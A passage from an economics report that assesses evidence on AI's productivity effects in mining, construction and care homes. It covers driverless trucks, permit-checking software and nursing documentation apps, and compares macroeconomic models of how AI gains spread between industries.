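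Suppose haulage makes up a third of a pit's operating costs, and those costs take 59 cents of each dollar of sales, which is the estimated share for labour and intermediate inputs across the sector. The 15 percent saving on haulage is then worth about 3 cents per dollar of sales, compared with 1.8 cents from a 20 percent cut in the price of professional and business services. But the trucks would save much less per dollar across the whole sector, because oil and gas extraction, which has no haul trucks, accounts for about four fifths of US mining's intermediate purchases.

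*Autonomous mining through cooperative driving and operations enabled by parallel intelligence* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2024) describes a system at Yimin, an open-pit coal mine in Inner Mongolia. Trucks and roadside posts carry cameras and laser scanners, a central scheduler assigns trips, and engineers test new software in a simulated copy of the mine. A truck stops if the simulation predicts that it will overturn.

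The Yimin trucks were about as efficient as human drivers, so their advantage came from running around the clock. Skillings reports that the same study found 35 percent more haulage shifts per truck on the busiest day, but that figure doesn't show the gain on an average day. Some of the researchers work for Waytous, a Beijing driverless-mining company. More than 30 mines have installed the system and produced over 30 million tons with it. That is about a million tons per mine, or 5,000 loads for a 200-ton truck, so many of the mines have probably used it only on a small scale.

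A mine can't get these gains just by buying driverless trucks. Skillings lists road quality, mixed traffic and unreliable communications as the main constraints, so the owner has to rebuild roads, keep staffed vehicles out of the trucks' way and cover the pit with a dependable network. This is easiest in a large new mine. Komatsu, a leading maker, had deployed just over 750 driverless trucks worldwide by 2024.

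Predictive maintenance asks less of the owner. Sensors record vibration, temperature and oil condition, a model learns which patterns come before a breakdown, and mechanics replace the part during a planned stop. Guerin, Dehoux and Nakhla (2026), in *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity*, cite an earlier study of underground equipment that found maintenance costs 8 percent lower and availability 10 percent higher. They also give the industry's usual formula for how well a machine is used:

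effectiveness = availability × utilisation × performance × quality

If availability rises from 80 to 88 percent and nothing else changes, effectiveness rises by 10 percent. But if the crusher is already running at full capacity, the extra hours only lengthen the queue in front of it, and the mine saves on repairs but doesn't produce more.

Dispatching is the mining job most like office work. Dispatchers watch separate screens for trucks, plant sensors and weather, and decide where to send each truck. The French mining company Eramet, where Guerin and Dehoux work, is testing a prototype for this job. A language model splits a dispatcher's question among specialised agents and combines their answers. People must approve any action that could do damage, and conventional control systems still handle everything that happens within milliseconds. Guerin and Dehoux give early figures for the prototype's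 cost and speed but leave a controlled evaluation for later, so their paper isn't yet evidence of higher output. Guerin and colleagues also count rain, which better dispatching can't prevent, among the main causes of unplanned stoppages in surface mines.

None of these measurements covers exploration, the part of mining that suppliers in professional services could most easily change. Geologists drill holes, analyse the samples, and estimate the metal content of the rock between the holes. AI could make those estimates better or cheaper. Uncertainty in them is costly because planners commit trucks and shovels before they know exactly where the ore is. Suppose 10 of every 100 truckloads sent to the mill turn out to be waste. If a model identified half of them, the mill would crush 5 percent less rock for the same metal, but the mine would still have to dig up those five loads and drive them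 to the dump.

Finding a new deposit takes much longer to pay off, because a company must first build the mine. National accounts also treat exploration as investment, so cheaper exploration lowers the cost of future mines but has little effect on the current costs of existing ones.

### Construction: what went wrong before AI

Value added per worker in American construction was about 40 percent lower in 2020 than in 1970, according to Goolsbee and Syverson (2022) in *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector*. They estimate that if construction productivity had grown by 1 percent a year instead of falling by about 1 percent, output per worker in the whole economy would be about 10 percent higher today.

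Construction didn't fall behind for lack of equipment. Its capital stock grew 7.8-fold between 1950 and 2020, compared with 6.5-fold for the whole economy. After 1970 its stock of software and research also grew faster than the economy's, but its productivity kept falling. This suggests that software alone may not turn the industry around, although construction started with almost none of either. In 2020, software and research made up 4.0 percent of construction's capital, compared with 7.4 percent across the economy.

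The fall in construction productivity could be a measurement error. Until 1969, construction prices and prices in general both rose by about 2.4 percent a year. From 1970, construction prices rose by 5.5 percent a year and general prices by 3.4 percent. If construction's price index overstates the increase, the industry's real output is higher than measured. When Goolsbee and Syverson used the general price index instead, construction productivity grew almost as fast as productivity in the whole economy.

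That calculation doesn't show which index is right, so they looked for what could have made building so expensive. The prices of builders' intermediate inputs rose about as fast as prices in general, pay rose only 0.14 percentage points a year faster than elsewhere, and profit margins barely changed. By the price equation, if prices rise faster than input costs while margins hold steady, either TFP is falling or the price index is wrong.

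Counting houses gives a measure of productivity that doesn't depend on the index. The industry completed 2.63 single-family houses per employee per year in the early 1990s and 2.35 in the late 2010s. Because houses got bigger, single-family floor space per employee still rose by about 0.5 percent a year, a quarter of the growth rate of output per worker across the economy.

Houses may also have improved in ways that floor space doesn't capture. Garcia and Molloy (2023), in *Reexamining Lackluster Productivity Growth in Construction*, tested this and concluded that the error is too small to change the overall finding of weak productivity growth, even on generous assumptions. Measurement error probably explains part of the decline, but not most of it. The evidence on physical output covers only housing, so it is less informative about roads, factories and data centres.

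### Small builders and slow permits

Garcia and Molloy also found that productivity fell most in places where building land is scarce, particularly where permits take a long time. One explanation, from D'Amico, Glaeser and colleagues in *Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?*, is that strict land-use rules favour small projects, which keep builders small and give them little reason to invest in technology. A $10,000 design system costs $2,500 a house for a firm that builds four houses and $25 a house for one that builds 400.

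The NBER research summary *The Stagnation of US Construction Productivity* (2025) reports that firms with more than 500 employees build over four times as many homes per employee as the smallest firms. The largest 1 percent of projects contained 37 percent of new homes in 1950–51 but only 24 percent in 2018–19. If half of the link between firm size and productivity is causal, home builders would be about 60 percent more productive with manufacturing's mix of firm sizes.

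The "half" is an assumption, and good builders may grow large because they are good. But evidence suggests that good builders don't grow as often as they should. Goolsbee and Syverson found that states with more productive construction industries did not gain a larger share of national construction between 1972 and 2017, and tended to lose share over five-year periods. So if a few builders learn to use AI well, they may not take much work from the rest.

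Construction's output per worker also fell in 16 of the 29 countries with OECD data for 1996 to 2019, so American land-use rules can't fully explain the US decline. Goldman Sachs economist Elsie Peng blames a mixture of technology, regulation and measurement. In Peng's figures, output per worker in US construction has fallen by 0.6 percent a year since 1965, while the wider economy's has grown by 1.6 percent. Stricter regulation accounts for 0.7 points of that 2.2-point gap, or about a third, according to Lesprom, a timber-trade news site that covered Peng's report.

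The decline has also made builders less dependent on suppliers. Intermediate inputs fell from 60.5 percent of construction's revenue in the early 1950s to 48.9 percent in 2016–20, while labour's share rose from 33.6 to 41.9 percent. The same percentage cut in suppliers' prices would therefore save a builder about a fifth less, as a share of revenue, than in the early 1950s.

### Construction: permits, bids and robots

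Cities have started to use AI to reduce delays in housing permitting. Stateline's *Cities turn to AI to speed housing permitting* (2026) describes Honolulu's use of CivCheck, a program that checks an application against local codes before a planner sees it. For houses and duplexes, the average number of review rounds fell from 3.4 to 1.4, and the average time fell from 73 days to 32.5.

Those figures come from the city and the vendor, and Honolulu changed its whole permit system in the same period. People who try a new checking tool may also prepare their applications more carefully than others. A newspaper's review found a smaller improvement for new building permits in general, with the median wait falling 40 percent to two and a half months.

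City of Seattle's *CivCheck AI Pre-Screening Pilot Report* describes a more informative test. CivCheck's staff ran 29 completed applications through the program and compared its findings with those of the city's reviewers. The reviewers had cited 90 problems when sending applications back. The program found 48 of these, missed 7, and had no check for the other 35. The city's headline accuracy of 87 percent covers only the 55 problems the program had checks for. The program caught 53 percent of all 90.

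The city then estimated how much time this could save if applicants had corrected every error that the program found.

| Median days, small residential projects in Seattle | Without AI | Checks used in the pilot | Broader checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking that the application is complete | 54.5 | 29 | 8 |
| Reviewing the design | 161 | 146 | 117 |

*The last column assumes that software can do every completeness check and can spare applicants one whole round of design review.*

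The design figures improve much less because about six teams review each design at the same time. If the zoning team takes 20 days and the drainage team takes 30, halving the zoning team's time saves the applicant no time. The program also passed designs that a reviewer later sent back in 6.4 percent of 1,262 checks on 57 applications, an average of more than one per application.

*Transforming Bellevue's Permitting System* (2026), written by the City of Bellevue, Washington, with its supplier Govstream.ai, reports that the share of complete applications would rise from 22 to 67 percent with the software. This projection comes from running 276 old permits through the software, so the actual gain also depends on whether applicants follow its advice. City staff estimated that a separate assistant saved them 152 hours in one month, or about 45 minutes for each of its nearly 200 users.

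If the builder of the $400,000 house has borrowed $100,000 for the land at 8 percent interest, getting a permit 46 days sooner, Seattle's most hopeful figure for completeness checks, would save about $1,000 in interest, or 0.25 percent of the price of the house. The effect on the number of homes could be much larger. Stateline cites a study of multifamily projects in Los Angeles from 2010 to 2022, which estimated that cutting approval times by a quarter would have raised housing production by almost 24 percent. The 46 days are about a quarter of the 185-day median for a Seattle building permit given by the San Francisco Budget and Legislative Analyst (2026), though the two figures cover different sets of projects.

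More homes means more work for builders, but not necessarily more homes per worker. The gain also wouldn't come through anything builders buy, because the city government uses the AI. If Garcia and Molloy are right about slow permits, faster permits could eventually raise productivity too, particularly if they made larger projects worthwhile.

Builders do some information work themselves, such as estimating. An estimator counts the doors and measures the pipe on a set of drawings, prices them and submits a bid. Software that reads drawings can speed this up, but much of the benefit to a contractor comes from winning jobs that competitors would otherwise have won. If five contractors bid for every job, each wins one bid in five on average. If AI lets all of them submit twice as many bids for the same number of jobs, each wins one in ten and they build as much as before. The industry gains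 only if estimators spend fewer hours per job built or if more accurate counts reduce wasted material.

Robots could help with the physical work. *ADAPT* (2025) tested a driverless forklift on a construction site against expert drivers. The forklift reached about 84 percent of the drivers' performance when moving pallets between spots on the ground, and its truck-loading times differed from theirs by 14 percent. On one run it moved only three of four pallets and a person had to step in. The human drivers were better at using tight spaces and lifted the forks while moving.

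A driverless forklift that works at 84 percent of the speed of a driven one may or may not save money, depending on the size of the site. Suppose a forklift costs $30 an hour and a driver or supervisor costs $45, so a driven forklift costs $75 an hour. If one supervisor can watch three driverless forklifts, each costs $45 an hour including a third of the supervisor's wage, and the cost per pallet falls by 29 percent, before paying for the sensors. On a small site with one forklift, the supervisor watches only one machine, and the cost per pallet rises by 19 percent. The small firms that make construction unproductive therefore have the least to gain from driverless forklifts.

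### Care: how much time the records take

In nursing homes, information work is mostly record-keeping. Nurses write down what residents ate, which medicines they took and how a wound is healing. Researchers often say that this takes about 30 percent of a nurse's time, and IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, cites an estimate of 40 percent. The time involved makes record-keeping an attractive task to automate with AI.

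*Time Savings Through an AI Speech Assistant for Nursing Documentation* (Schwabe, 2026) reports a lower figure from direct observation. Observers followed 52 registered nurses in 14 German care homes through whole morning shifts, about 770 hours, and timed each task on a phone. Record-keeping took 54 minutes of a planned eight-hour shift, or 11 percent. Other shifts may differ, and the observers counted only a fixed list of tasks. But the nurses had estimated 67 minutes, so people seem to overestimate how long a job they dislike takes.

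When the observers returned about eight weeks after the homes introduced a phone app that turns speech into structured records, nurses spent 39 minutes per shift on records. After adjusting for differences between nurses and homes, the saving was 15 minutes per shift, or 28 percent (95 percent confidence interval 8 to 22 minutes), though the nurses thought they had saved 31 minutes.

The study has no control group, so a quieter season or some other change could explain part of the saving. The observers worked for the company that makes the app, although they received no bonus tied to the result and were trained by researchers from the Berlin hospital Charité. Eight nurses dropped out. The rest rated their records as slightly less complete than before, though the difference could be due to chance, and nobody checked the actual records.

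The best comparison with a control group comes from *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a trial that randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians to one of two AI note-takers or to their usual methods for two months from November 2024. Doctors using one of the tools, Nabla, cut their documentation time by nearly 10 percent relative to the control group, according to the trade magazine 24x7. The results may not carry over to nurses, because a nurse's shift consists of dozens of short tasks, while a doctor's appointment is a single conversation that software can record. If they did, the nurses would save about 5 minutes a shift instead of 15.

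American nursing homes certified by the public insurance programmes Medicare or Medicaid must also assess every resident using a long standard form, the Minimum Data Set. IntuitionLabs cites a vendor's claim that AI cuts the time needed to prepare the form by 60 percent. It also cites a simulated study of outpatient visits in which 70 percent of AI-drafted notes contained errors, which staff would have to find. In the German homes, nurses spent more time reviewing entries after the app arrived, though still under two minutes a shift.

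### Who keeps the saving in care

Fifteen minutes is 3 percent of an eight-hour shift. If registered nurses account for a quarter of a home's payroll, and payroll takes 57 cents of each dollar of revenue, the time saved is worth about 0.4 cents per dollar, before the cost of the app. Even if aides, cooks and all other staff saved as much time, the total would be less than 2 cents.

A home can't easily turn the saved minutes into lower staffing costs anyway. Four nurses on a morning shift save an hour between them, which isn't enough to run the shift with three. Staffing rules also limit cuts. Certified American homes must have a registered nurse on duty for at least eight hours a day, and many states set minimum hours of care per resident. A home already at the minimum can't cut hours, however much time its software saves.

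The time saved then goes to residents, to breaks or to less overtime. That may be the best use of it, but better care doesn't raise a home's measured output. Rostering software can lower costs more directly. If it fills a gap with one of the home's own staff instead of an expensive agency nurse, staffing costs fall that week and residents get the same hours of care.

Payment rules determine who benefits when a care home saves money. Suppose a state programme pays $300 a day for each of a home's 100 residents, about $11 million a year, and cheaper accounting and software cut the home's costs by 1.5 percent, or $164,000. While the rate stays at $300, the home keeps the whole saving and pass-through is zero. If the state later recalculates its rates from homes' reported costs, the rate falls by $4.50 a day and taxpayers get the whole saving. Competition has little effect in either case, so economic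 models that link pass-through to rivals' prices don't apply well to care.

Some gains from AI record-keeping come from higher Medicare payments rather than lower costs. Medicare's daily rate for a nursing home depends partly on the conditions that staff enter in the Minimum Data Set, so if AI helps them record conditions they used to overlook, the home's revenue rises while the cost of looking after residents stays the same. The home would have a good reason to buy the software, but an economist who looked only at its profits would mistake a transfer from taxpayers for a gain in productivity.

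### Buying a tool and changing the work

| | Mining | Construction | Care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Driverless trucks | Permit-checking software | Speech app for nursing records |
| Result | About 700 more hours a year per truck, by company estimates | About half of the reasons for sending applications back, in a test on old permits | 15 minutes saved per morning shift, without a control group |
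| Who pays for it | The mine, mostly as investment | City governments | The care home, usually as a subscription |
| What else has to change | Roads, traffic and control rooms | Applicants' habits and the slowest review team | Rosters |
| What limits the gain | Ore quality, weather and the crusher's capacity | Small firms and one-off sites | Staffing rules and payment rates |

If professional and business services become 20 percent cheaper, buyers in mining, construction and care save at most about 2 percent without reorganising. Larger gains depend on buyers reorganising, as factories did when they replaced line shafts with electric motors.

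Mining is in the best position to do that. Its companies are often large and already spend heavily on equipment, and a mine owner can redesign a pit's roads without asking customers. The main delay is waiting for existing mines and trucks to reach the end of their lives. A care home also controls its own routines, but it can't choose its minimum staffing or, for many residents, its price. A state could change how it sets that price so that homes keep part of any saving for a fixed number of years, though taxpayers would then benefit later.

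Construction has the widest gap between the possible savings from suppliers and those from reorganisation. The 60 percent figure for home builders with factory-sized firms is about thirty times the saving from cheaper professional services, so the gap would be large even if that figure is much too high. AI might close some of the gap by giving a four-person firm the estimating and scheduling skills of a large one. It would do less if large builders owe their advantage to building the same house hundreds of times on one piece of land, which software can't enable a small firm to do.

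## Model projections of how AI gains spread between industries

Workplace studies measure AI's effect in a single setting, such as one mine or one morning shift. To project its effect on a whole economy, economists combine these measurements with an input-output table, and they must first choose which industries AI makes more productive. Some assume that AI raises productivity only at firms that sell digital products, so a construction firm gains only through what it buys. Others assume that AI raises productivity directly in every industry, including construction, where estimators and bookkeepers use it too. Two models can therefore project similar GDP gains but different gains for construction, mining and care.

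### A separate gain for every industry

Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024), in *Miracle or Myth?*, an OECD study, calculate each industry's TFP gain over ten years as the product of three numbers:

TFP gain = gain on a task when people use AI × share of the industry's tasks that AI can speed up × share of businesses that adopt AI

They set the first number at 30 percent for every industry, based on experiments. The *Supplemental Appendix* to a later article by the same authors lists seven of these. In one, call-centre workers dealt with 15 percent more customers, and in another, freelance programmers finished a coding task in 56 percent less time. The average across the seven was 37 percent, or 31 percent without the three studies of programmers.

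These averages mix time savings with output increases. A writer who needs 40 percent less time per text can write 67 percent more texts, because 1 ÷ 0.6 is 1.67. When Filippucci and colleagues convert all the results to extra output, the average excluding programmers rises to 41 percent. So 30 percent is a cautious summary of the experiments, but it may be too high as a forecast for a business, which gains only if people use the saved time well. None of the seven studies took place in a mine, on a building site or in a care home.

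The second number, exposure, comes from ratings by Eloundou and colleagues of the tasks in each American occupation. A task counts as exposed if a language model would let a person do it much faster. A broader measure also counts tasks that would need extra software built on the model. Both measures are based on 2023 models, so they probably understate what AI can do now. On the narrower measure, *AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026) finds average exposure of 52 percent in IT services, 48 percent in finance and 45 percent in professional services. In construction, exposure ranges from about 10 to 20 percent, depending on how many managers, professionals and clerks a country's builders employ.

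For the third number, the adoption rate, the 2024 study uses 23 percent in a slow case and 40 percent in a fast one. The first is roughly the share of American firms that used electricity ten years after it became easy to use, and the second is roughly the share that used computers or the internet at the same stage. Adoption means regular use of AI in core business functions, which about 4 percent of American firms reported in 2024. The Census Bureau's latest rate of 25.0 percent counts use in any function, so it doesn't mean that adoption has already reached the slow case's level.

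In the slow case, the TFP of an engineering practice rises by 0.30 × 0.45 × 0.23, or 3.1 percent, over ten years. A builder's TFP rises by 1.0 percent, because its exposure is 15 percent rather than 45 percent. These gains apply to labour and capital but not to materials, and value added is about half of a builder's sales, so the builder saves about 0.5 percent of its costs, or $2,100 on the $400,000 house.

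The builder also saves through its suppliers. If value added is three quarters of the engineers' sales, their prices fall by 2.3 percent. A builder that spends 10 cents of each dollar on professional and business services then saves another 0.23 percent, or about $900. The builder's own gain is more than twice as large, even though construction has little exposure to AI.

That holds only if builders adopt AI as fast as engineers. In the Census surveys, construction firms report using AI at about a third of the rate of professional firms. At a third of the assumed adoption, the builder's own saving falls to about $700, less than the saving from suppliers.

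### From industries to the whole economy

Filippucci and colleagues model an economy in which each industry combines its own labour and capital with purchased inputs. They calculate AI's total effect on productivity as a direct effect, plus savings passed to customers through lower input prices, minus a loss from the Baumol effect. For the United States, they project that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points to annual TFP growth. The projected gain in annual growth of output per worker is larger, at 0.4 to 0.9 points, because more productive firms also invest more.

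The TFP range can be roughly reproduced without an input-output table. A gain of 0.25 points a year is about 2.5 percent over ten years, which is 0.30 × 0.23 × 36 percent exposure. A gain of 0.6 points a year is 0.30 × 0.40 × 50 percent exposure. Both exposure figures are plausible, because the narrower measure ranges from 20 to 40 percent across OECD and G20 countries and the broader one from just over 30 to 60 percent. The savings passed to customers don't need to be added, because industries can be weighted by their shares of GDP when the gains apply only to labour and capital, as Syrquin pointed out. Supply chains then affect who receives the gain but hardly change the total.

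Adoption explains more of the range than exposure does. Going from 23 to 40 percent adoption multiplies the result by 1.7, while going from 36 to 50 percent exposure multiplies it by 1.4. The estimates have also risen. *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) gives 0.3 to 0.7 points for the United States, and *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) projects up to 0.9 points from 65 American industries. With the same 30 percent gain and 50 percent exposure, reaching 0.9 would take 60 percent adoption, the share of Americans who had mobile phones after ten years.

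*Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) projects that several other G7 countries will gain up to 50 percent less from AI than the United States and Britain, because their finance and IT services sectors are smaller and their firms adopt AI more slowly.

### Why Acemoglu's estimate is so much lower

*The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024) projects that AI will raise TFP by no more than about 0.7 percent over ten years, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. It uses a similar method but applies it once to the whole economy, using Hulten's theorem. It estimates that about 20 percent of tasks are exposed to AI, and that using AI will be cost-effective within ten years for 23 percent of those, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. AI saves about 27 percent of the labour cost of these tasks. Labour is a little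 over half of their total cost, so the total cost falls by about 15 percent. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 15 percent gives the 0.7 percent gain in TFP.

The slow case in *Miracle or Myth?* also assumes 23 percent, yet its gain is three and a half times as large as Acemoglu's. Higher exposure (36 instead of 20 percent) accounts for roughly half of the difference. The rest arises because Filippucci and colleagues apply the 30 percent to labour and capital together, while Acemoglu applies it only to labour. They reason that a consultant who finishes a report sooner also frees up a desk and a computer. Counting both seems reasonable for desk work, since an office firm can give up floor space over ten years, but less so for a mine, where saving a planner's time doesn't free up a truck.

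Filippucci and colleagues also point out that Acemoglu treats a 40 percent time saving in the experiments as a 40 percent gain in productivity, although it allows 67 percent more output. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, keep Acemoglu's formula but choose different values from the same research and get about 0.6 points a year. Acemoglu, by contrast, argues that the early experiments may overstate later gains because they covered tasks that are easy to learn and easy to check. Gains will probably be smaller where success depends on context, as it does in much care and construction work.

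Acemoglu's calculation treats the economy as a whole, so it gives no separate result for builders or nursing homes. A model from the Bank for International Settlements does distinguish industries. In *The impact of artificial intelligence on output and inflation*, Aldasoro, Doerr and colleagues (2024) give each industry a permanent productivity gain based on its exposure to AI and link the industries through their purchases from one another. They find that an industry's exposure does little to predict how much its output grows in the long run.

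The BIS model also implies that, for the same rise in aggregate productivity, output grows twice as much when AI improves consumption-goods industries as when it improves investment-goods industries. Foerster and colleagues' model of steady growth implied the opposite. They may disagree because the BIS model also follows the years of adjustment.

### When slow industries reduce the total

The *Supplemental Appendix* includes a simple model of when the Baumol effect matters. Suppose the economy has two equally large industries, offices and care, which use only labour, and AI raises productivity only in offices. The table applies the appendix's formulas to a small and a large productivity gain, for three elasticities of substitution between office work and care.

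| Growth in total output when office productivity | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 0.5, workers can move | Elasticity 0.5, workers can't move | Elasticity 0.1, workers can move | Elasticity 0.1, workers can't move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rises by 12 percent | 5.8% | 5.7% | 5.7% | 5.7% | 4.4% |
| doubles | 41% | 37% | 33% | 34% | 8% |

Growth is faster when workers can move into industries that don't improve, a shift often described as the Baumol effect. If office workers can't leave, they produce far more office work than people want at the old price, so its price falls sharply. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and doubled office productivity, the price of office work relative to care falls by three quarters when workers are stuck and by half when they can move. When they can move, enough go into care to raise its output by 17 percent, even though care workers are no more productive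 and care buys nothing from offices.

Filippucci and colleagues find that the Baumol effect is large only when gains are uneven, demand hardly responds to prices, and workers and capital cannot move freely. The first row shows why the effect is otherwise small. In the fast case of *Miracle or Myth?*, even an industry with every task exposed would gain only 12 percent (0.30 × 0.40).

The slides *Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2025) describe two further scenarios under these unfavourable conditions. In one, AI doubles productivity on exposed tasks in the three most exposed industries and raises it by 14 percent elsewhere. In the other, AI combined with robots also does routine physical work, so the gains reach many more industries. The second scenario produces larger gains for the economy and is the only one in which much of the gain originates in construction and mining.

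The slides also show that the TFP of American computer and electronics makers rose by around 800 percent between 1995 and 2007, while their share of value added fell only from 2.2 to 1.7 percent. If nothing else had affected the share, the appendix's formula for mobile workers would imply an elasticity of about 0.9. This figure is rough because imports and new uses for computers also affected the share, but it is far above Atalay's year-to-year estimates.

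### Raising productivity only at digital suppliers

Dueñas and Mandel (2026), in *Structural economic change under the digital transformation*, raise total factor productivity by 35 percent over ten years in six supplier industries: office machinery and computers, electrical machinery, communications equipment, medical and precision instruments, post and telecommunications, and computer services. They leave it unchanged in every other industry. Engineering, law, accounting and finance are among the buyers in this model, so an engineering practice gets cheaper computing but doesn't itself become more productive.

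The model uses 2022 data and has one firm for each of 163 industries in each of 49 countries and regions. In each of its 20 steps a year, firms move their prices halfway towards the level at which supply would meet demand, and they gradually adjust what they buy. Workers gradually move to better-paid industries in their own country, mainly ones that use similar inputs to their old industry.

Dueñas and Mandel run the model under two assumptions about how easily digital products replace labour and capital. In the *low-embeddedness* version, every industry buys digital products as separate inputs, with an elasticity of 0.33 between them and the industry's own labour and capital. In the *high-embeddedness* version, 49 industries highly exposed to digital technology combine digital products directly with labour and capital, with an elasticity of 0.80. For example, a retailer could then use software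 to replace some of its clerks.

If digital products become cheaper relative to labour by the full productivity gain, or 26 percent, a firm with an elasticity of 0.33 uses about 10 percent more of them per worker, and a firm with an elasticity of 0.80 uses about 27 percent more. Mining and construction are not among the 49 industries, so they keep the lower elasticity in both versions. Health and social work, which includes care homes and hospitals, gets the higher one. The classification therefore assumes that care can replace labour with digital products more easily than construction can.

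| Change after ten years of productivity growth and five more of adjustment | Low embeddedness | High embeddedness |
|---|---|---|
| EU gross output | about +4% | about +5% |
| EU GDP | about +3% | slightly more than +3% |
| Chinese and Korean gross output | smaller | about +11% |

Gross output rises more than GDP because, as in the three-industry example, cheaper inputs raise a buyer's output but not its value added. The GDP gain hardly depends on how digital products enter production. By Hulten's theorem, a 35 percent productivity gain in industries whose sales equal about a tenth of GDP raises GDP by about 3 percent, regardless of which industries buy from them.

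Further tests by Dueñas and Mandel support the same conclusion. With a 40 percent productivity gain, raising the elasticity of substitution among labour, capital and embedded digital products from 0.50 to 1.25 increases growth in world gross output from 6.1 to 9.1 percent, but growth in GDP only from 4.1 to 4.5 percent. In this model, the elasticity mostly affects how much industries trade with one another.

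Some industries shrink even though their inputs become cheaper. Farming and food production fall below their starting level in Mexico and India under both assumptions. Mining output grows in some countries and falls in others, and Canadian mining does worse with high embeddedness than with low. One likely reason is that each country has a fixed number of workers, so every hour that digital industries gain comes from another industry. Services lose less than 1 percent of their hours.

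In Dueñas and Mandel's main runs, workers move into the digital industries, with hours rising by 8 to 10 percent for some skill groups in Japan, Brazil, Italy and France. This is surprising because all the elasticities in those runs are below one, and in the appendix's model, workers leave the industry that improves when elasticities are below one. Dueñas and Mandel attribute the movement to productivity, substitution and supply links together, without separating their effects. They also note that the economy may not have settled when the simulation ends. Until someone explains why the two models differ, the losses in farming and mining are weak evidence that cheaper digital products would harm physical industries.

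### Gains that arrive through trade

*AI Meets Trade* applies the three-number formula to every industry in 76 countries and links them through the OECD's international tables for 2019. In the model, workers can move between industries in their own country, but each industry's capital stays where it is. Purchases from different industries are complements, while buyers can switch more easily between countries supplying the same product, such as Turkish and Chinese steel.

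In the central scenario, AI adds 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points a year to growth in income per person, depending on the country. These figures differ from the earlier TFP estimates mostly by definition, because Filippucci and colleagues multiply the model's gains by 1.5 to allow for extra investment. Without that adjustment, the highest figure would be 0.63. Adoption matters more than the mix of industries. If every country adopted AI as fast as the United States, even the countries that benefit least would gain about 0.7 points a year in output per worker, instead of about 0.1.

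The model also simulates one country at a time adopting no AI while all the others do, which directly tests how much a country gains through purchases alone. In this case, the median OECD country gains only about 0.03 points a year. Its imports get cheaper, but its exporters lose sales to foreign rivals that have adopted AI, which cancels nearly all of the saving.

Industries that don't adopt AI can still gain from it if they don't compete with adopters. A Dutch builder doesn't compete with its software supplier, and foreign builders can't put up houses in Utrecht from abroad. The same is true of nursing homes. Both would save only a little on inputs, but competition from adopters wouldn't cancel those savings. A mine is more like the country in the test because it sells a standard product on a world market. If its foreign rivals cut their costs with AI and it doesn't, the price of its ore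 falls whether or not its software gets cheaper.

Consistent with this distinction, reported prices fall least in industries with little exposure, including construction. Mining prices fall by more than the industry's own productivity gain, which Filippucci and colleagues attribute to strong competition between sellers of similar products. Cheaper purchased inputs could also explain part of the extra fall, since a producer's price reflects its suppliers' savings as well as its own.

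In a separate calculation, adoption itself spreads from suppliers to customers, because countries that buy from leading users of AI learn from them and adopt it faster. With strong learning, productivity gains triple in some Latin American countries and rise by 30 to 40 percent in several Central and Eastern European ones. But this strength is assumed, and it is well above what earlier research on innovation found. Jiao and colleagues' study of American companies also found no support for adoption spreading this way.

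### What the models imply for the three sectors

| | Acemoglu | Filippucci and colleagues, US model | Filippucci and colleagues, trade model | Dueñas and Mandel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where AI raises productivity | Exposed tasks, averaged over the economy | Every industry | Every industry in 76 countries | Six digital industries |
| Substitution | Plays no part | Fairly elastic demand, or very inelastic | Below one between industries, higher between countries | 0.33 or 0.80 between digital products and labour or capital |
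| Can workers move? | Plays no part | Freely, or not at all | Yes, but capital can't | Slowly |
| Mining | No separate result | Low exposure in metal mines and quarries, higher in oil and gas | Price falls by more than its own TFP gain | Output grows in some countries, shrinks in others |
| Construction | No separate result | Among the least exposed | Among the smallest price falls | Counted within services |
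| Care | No separate result | Fairly high exposure, but includes hospitals | No separate result | Counted within services |

For mining, construction and care, the most important difference between the projections is where the gain starts. Dueñas and Mandel project a 3 percent rise in EU GDP, or about 0.3 points a year, which is within the range *Miracle or Myth?* gives for the United States. An estimate of the total therefore can't show whether construction firms gained from their own use of AI or from their suppliers' use.

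In the models where every industry gains, the result for construction depends mostly on how fast builders adopt AI. *AI Meets Trade* assumes that adoption rises by the same number of percentage points in every industry. This roughly matches the surveys, in which the adoption gap between information and construction firms has hardly changed since last winter. But the assumption is generous for a small bricklaying firm, and it gives builders a gain from their own AI use even if none reaches them through supply chains.

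The elasticity of substitution and the mobility of workers have little effect on total output when gains are as small as those in these studies. They would matter much more if AI made office work several times as productive. In the two-industry example, doubling office productivity raises total output by 8 to 41 percent, depending on those two assumptions. Forecasts of very large gains therefore need better evidence on both assumptions than forecasts of half a percentage point a year. For care, it matters most whether former office workers could and would take the jobs.

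The trade model also leaves out changes in markups, and Dueñas and Mandel start from an economy in which no firm makes a profit above its costs. Both therefore come close to assuming that suppliers eventually pass on all their savings. If suppliers kept part of them, a builder would save less on what it buys but would still get the full gain from using AI in its own office.

None of these models lets cheaper services change how a builder or a mine works. In Dueñas and Mandel, buyers can change how much of each input they buy, but the inputs, suppliers and technology stay the same. In the OECD models, an industry improves only as its businesses adopt AI for tasks they already do. Factories made most of their gains from electric motors by changing how they worked, and a projection built this way would have missed those gains.
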